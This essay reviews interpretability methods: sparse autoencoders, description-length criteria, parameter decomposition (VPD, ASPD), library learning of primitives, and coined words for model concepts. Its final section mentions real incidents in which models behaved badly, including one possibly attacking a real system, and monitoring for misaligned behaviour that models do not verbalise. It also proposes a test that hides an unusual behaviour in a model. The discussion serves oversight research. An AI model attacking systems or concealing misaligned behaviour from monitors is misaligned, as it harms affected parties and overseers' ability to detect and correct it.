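| A form from a short list | MIPS, which chooses between logical and counting formulas | the list |

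Nothing in the table can produce a form that nobody put on its list.

### Choosing a dictionary by its total length

A sparse autoencoder's penalty favours nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" and "red circle" over six latents for the three colours and three shapes. In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed instead that researchers choose dictionaries by description length, which also counts the bits needed to write down the dictionary.

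Suppose that all nine combinations are equally common and that each direction takes 800 bits to write. Naming an object's colour and shape separately takes log₂3 + log₂3 = 3.17 bits, and naming its combination takes log₂9, which is also 3.17 bits. The dictionary with six entries takes 4,800 bits and the one with nine takes 7,200, so the six separate latents give the shorter description for any number of objects.

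This result assumes a code in which every object has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that can list any two of the six latents must distinguish 15 pairs, which takes log₂15 = 3.91 bits per object. That is 0.74 bits more than the nine combinations need, so after about 3,260 objects the nine-combination dictionary gives the shorter total description. SAEs train on far more examples than that. Counting the strength of each active latent would favour the nine combinations even more, because the six-latent dictionary must record two strengths per object. So description length can correct the SAE's preference only if researchers choose a code that already suits the data.

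### Splitting the weights into parts

Activations are the results of a network's computation, while the weights determine how the network computes them. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for atoms in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a complete language model, after earlier versions had worked mainly on toy networks. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum:

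W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + uₙvₙᵀ.

Each part reads the input along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. If the input has no component along v, the part has no effect.

The same matrix can be written as many different sums of parts. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers could have one part for each number, or one part that copies their sum and another that copies their difference, suitably scaled. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone don't determine which parts the network uses. The inputs can help identify them. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, the first version needs only one part for each input, while the second needs both.

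VPD trains a second network to predict how important each part is on each token. It then checks that the model's output stays the same when the unimportant parts run at any strength between zero and full. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random strengths and also searches for the strengths that change the output most. Penalties favour decompositions in which few parts matter on each token and each part matters on few tokens.

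The test with arbitrary strengths rules out decompositions that only memorise the inputs. Suppose a matrix copies the two coordinates of the weekday circle. It could be split into seven parts, each of which reads the direction for one day and writes the same direction. If only Tuesday's part is on, Tuesday comes out correctly. If all seven are on, it comes out at 3.5 times its correct size, and other mixtures of strengths also change its direction. Two parts, one for each coordinate, pass the test. On this example, VPD would return coordinates and an SAE would return days, although little in VPD would favour one pair of perpendicular axes over another.

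Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 parts but used about 10,000, and a typical token needed 205. When they varied the maximum number of parts eightfold, the number used barely changed. In transcoders, which learn sparse features that imitate MLP blocks, the number of latents used grew roughly in proportion to the maximum.

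They also edited a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, and the model then tended to complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This is good evidence that the part does what its label suggests, although they chose an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers kept only the parts marked as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. A longer search for damaging combinations of parts could also ruin the output by changing only those marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because such a search can exploit tiny amounts of interference, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

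VPD's developers say it makes fewer assumptions than dictionary methods, since any combination of its parts is a valid set of weights for the original architecture. This is an advantage over training a replacement with a different design. But the developers still chose to build each part from one read direction and one write direction, and some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of their input, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. VPD also minimises the description length of the weights in use, while the developers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

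### Previous-token attention across several heads

A learned unit can differ from the one researchers would have chosen, as the step "fetch the previous token" shows. An attention head scores a pair of positions by comparing a query vector from the position that reads with a key vector from the position it might read. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. A researcher who used whole heads as primitives would probably call it the previous-token head.

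Bushnaq and colleagues found instead that one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights produce this behaviour in several heads. Both parts are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query parts had no visible effect. The heads seem to collect somewhat different information from the previous token.

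The same query part also works with a second key part, which is important on punctuation, line breaks and a few common words. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text. The model therefore uses one part in two mechanisms, as Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons for months and plain sums. Library learning would need to find such reuse, although these examples show it only within single models.

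### Larger models and narrower targets

Cao and colleagues developed ASPD, which made parameter decomposition practical for larger models by training each part to reproduce the output of its own matrix. VPD trains against the output of the whole model, which gives a weaker signal to matrices many layers before that output. ASPD also ties each weight part to a feature in the activations, which determines when the part is active.

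They tested one matrix in each of three models, including Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma-2-2B, a judge picking the odd text out of five was right 62 per cent of the time for ASPD's parts and 20 per cent for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD did badly in this setting, but in its own four-layer model its parts had been about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders. ASPD also recovered parts with known roles in indirect object identification, such as detecting a repeated name, without using labels from the earlier circuit.

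However, ASPD selects its parts with a sparse code like an SAE's, so its explanation language shares some of the SAE's assumptions. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's tests with arbitrary strengths, because the tests had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Without those tests, the seven-part description of the weekday matrix would be acceptable again.

Researchers who care about one kind of input may not need to decompose the whole network. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look for the parts that process chosen inputs and let one large component handle the rest. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation that the published full decomposition used. This could make it practical to collect decompositions from many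 networks, although the choice of inputs would again limit which mechanisms the collection includes.

### What researchers have tried with libraries

VPD includes a step that resembles library learning. Each part belongs to a single weight matrix, but a clustering algorithm can group parts that are important together when doing so shortens the total description. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used these groups because the individual parts were already fairly readable. The algorithm compares parts only at the same token position, but the two steps of an induction head happen at different positions. It could therefore miss the combination that a library for copying would need.

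The most direct attempt at a library of transformer operations is an early student project on RASP. Its author rewrote some published RASP programs in a form that DreamCoder could read. DreamCoder's own compressor struggled to find even the combination of `select` and `aggregate`. Stitch did better, and found this fragment with an empty slot:

`aggregate(select(indices, ?, less than), tokens)`

The fragment occurred in a program for running averages and one for reversing a sequence. But each position in a reversed sequence has to read exactly one other position, so the comparison should be "equal", as it is elsewhere in the same project. The "less than" was apparently a mistake in the rewritten program. Without that mistake, the fragment would have occurred only once in the examples shown, and Stitch could at most have shared a version with the comparison left open between the two programs.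 People had also written all the programs, so even a correct fragment would have been evidence about RASP programmers more than about trained networks.

Direct evidence is very limited. No published study appears to have extracted programs from a set of trained networks, learned new primitives from those programs, and tested the primitives on other networks.

### An imaginary library for copying

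A made-up experiment can show what such a study would involve. Suppose researchers extract D-RASP programs from 20 small networks, and three of the programs copy text. Each of the three contains a six-symbol fragment that fetches the previous token:

`aggregate(select(pos, pos, one back), token)`

Defining it once as a primitive, `previous`, saves 3 × 5 − 6 = 9 symbols. The next step in each copying program is then

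`aggregate(select(token, previous, same), token)`.

This is the same lookup as in the copying program from the D-RASP study. It also has six symbols and occurs three times, so defining it saves another nine symbols. The library now has a single primitive for "what followed this token earlier", which is what an induction head computes.

So far the example assumes that somebody has named the pattern "one back". In an extracted program, the pattern starts as a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and two networks are unlikely to have identical tables. Stitch looks for exact repeats, so it would find nothing to share. The researchers could store one table in the library and, for each program, list only the entries that differ from it. For inputs of 50 tokens, the full table has 2,500 entries, which take 20,000 bits at 8 bits each. A program that differs in 30 entries needs only about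 580 bits to list them.

The system could then learn "one back" without being given it. But a table for 50 positions doesn't cover position 51. To learn the general rule, the system needs a base language in which it can subtract one from a position.

The researchers would then test the library on networks from ten tasks set aside at the start. They need to hold out whole tasks because two networks trained on the same task may use the same program. For each network, they would run the same search with the base language, the hand-written D-RASP library and the learned library. They could then compare how many networks each one explains and how long the explanations are, including any definitions a reader has to learn. They should also change the intermediate values named in the programs and check that the networks respond as predicted.

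Another control would use a library learned from networks with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual statistical analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can similarly give plausible explanations of random networks, so the paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. If the library from random networks worked as well as the one from trained networks, the trained networks' primitives would probably reflect the extraction method rather than anything those networks had learned.

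### Why a learned library might fail

The main reason to learn primitives is that networks use methods researchers don't expect, such as adding whole numbers by rotation. Learning could also reduce the influence of researchers' habits on the choice of primitives. The hand-written D-RASP library had no name for most of the operations in the published programs. If some of those operations recur, a learned library could define them once and shorten later explanations that use them.

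But library learning starts from explanations in an existing language. A D-RASP program for clock arithmetic might consist of large tables of numbers. Compression could find that two tables are similar and add a shared term for them, but it could not express either table as a rotation unless the base language had angles or waves.

Mechanisms that the old language can't express may never enter the collection. When extraction fails at layer normalisation, as it did for some networks in the D-RASP study, a primitive learned from successful extractions would not help. The library could keep improving on the kinds of network that researchers can already explain without helping them explain the rest. Parameter decomposition is more promising because it can find parts of a network without first needing a successful program.

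Compression can also turn coincidences into primitives. Suppose a collection contains 50 fragments drawn at random from 100 equally likely ones. There are 19,600 ways to choose three of them, and the chance that a given three are identical is 1 in 10,000, so we should expect about two sets of three matching fragments by chance. Defining a primitive for any fragment of two or more symbols that occurs three times shortens the collection, so the system would accept these fragments as new primitives. Tests on other tasks would expose most of them, since they are unlikely to save space there too.

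A useful primitive may be hard to understand, like some of DreamCoder's drawing routines. If neurons are mostly readable, as Cammarata argues, researchers would have less need to learn the basic units, but they would still need terms for what groups of neurons do together.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for a machine's concepts. They argue that a familiar label such as "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. A new word is a reminder that the two may differ. The word also has to be at a useful level of detail, and the concept has to be close enough to what people already know for them to learn it.

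In their experiments, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model, and trained only the vector for that word on pairs of better and worse responses. They trained one such word to make Gemma meet length requirements. When they asked in ordinary English for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never met the requirement. With the new word, it did so much more often.

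Another new word, used to request variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied when the model was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten uniform random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance.

Both of those words communicate a human concept to the model, whereas a third experiment tried to communicate a model's concept to humans. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for the ones it scored highly, as a kind of machine "good". Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. One "extremely not good" request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced a refusal. The training hadn't included "not", so this is some evidence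 that the new word can combine with ordinary ones.

It is weaker evidence that people can learn a network's concepts this way. The researchers still had to read the answers and describe what the answers had in common, and the word didn't identify which part of the network computes the score. A new primitive in a library, by contrast, would identify a computation, but somebody would have to work out what the computation means.

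Whether a new word is worth learning depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's length relative to what the reader already knows, and treat explanations as relative to the explainer's concepts and aims. In the imaginary library, a reader who had never seen the term "one back" would need the 20,000-bit table to understand it. A specialist who uses the term in 100 explanations might accept this, since it adds an average of 200 bits to each. Someone who needs only one explanation would do better with a longer description in familiar terms.

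This doesn't make every language equally good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so an explanation can be wrong about a network however well it suits the reader. But faithfulness alone can't settle how much detail to include. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that researchers may treat the choice of parts as purely empirical while relying on unexamined assumptions about what a good explanation is. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, similarly argues that the field needs a clearer account of the units of computation. The essay suggests looking for parts that training selects together, which would give researchers some evidence about combinations of parts that doesn't depend on how much those combinations shorten a program.

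### Choosing the language by its use

Researchers with a practical question can choose whichever explanation language helps answer it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to AI safety.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. Another is that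 the company has had to investigate real incidents in which its models behaved badly.

An investigator who wants to know whether a model was aware that it was attacking a real system needs a reliable way to detect that concept. A compact account of how the model copies text would not help, even if every primitive in it were correct. A few concepts chosen by people may be enough for a question this specific, and researchers can check them against the model's actions.

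The practical approach works less well when investigators don't know what to ask. According to Lindsey, one of the team's current directions is monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and some of that behaviour may not match any concept on an investigator's list. Learned primitives could be useful there even if they never fully describe the model. Researchers could test this by hiding an unusual behaviour in a model and checking whether investigators with a learned vocabulary find it more often than investigators who choose their own concepts.
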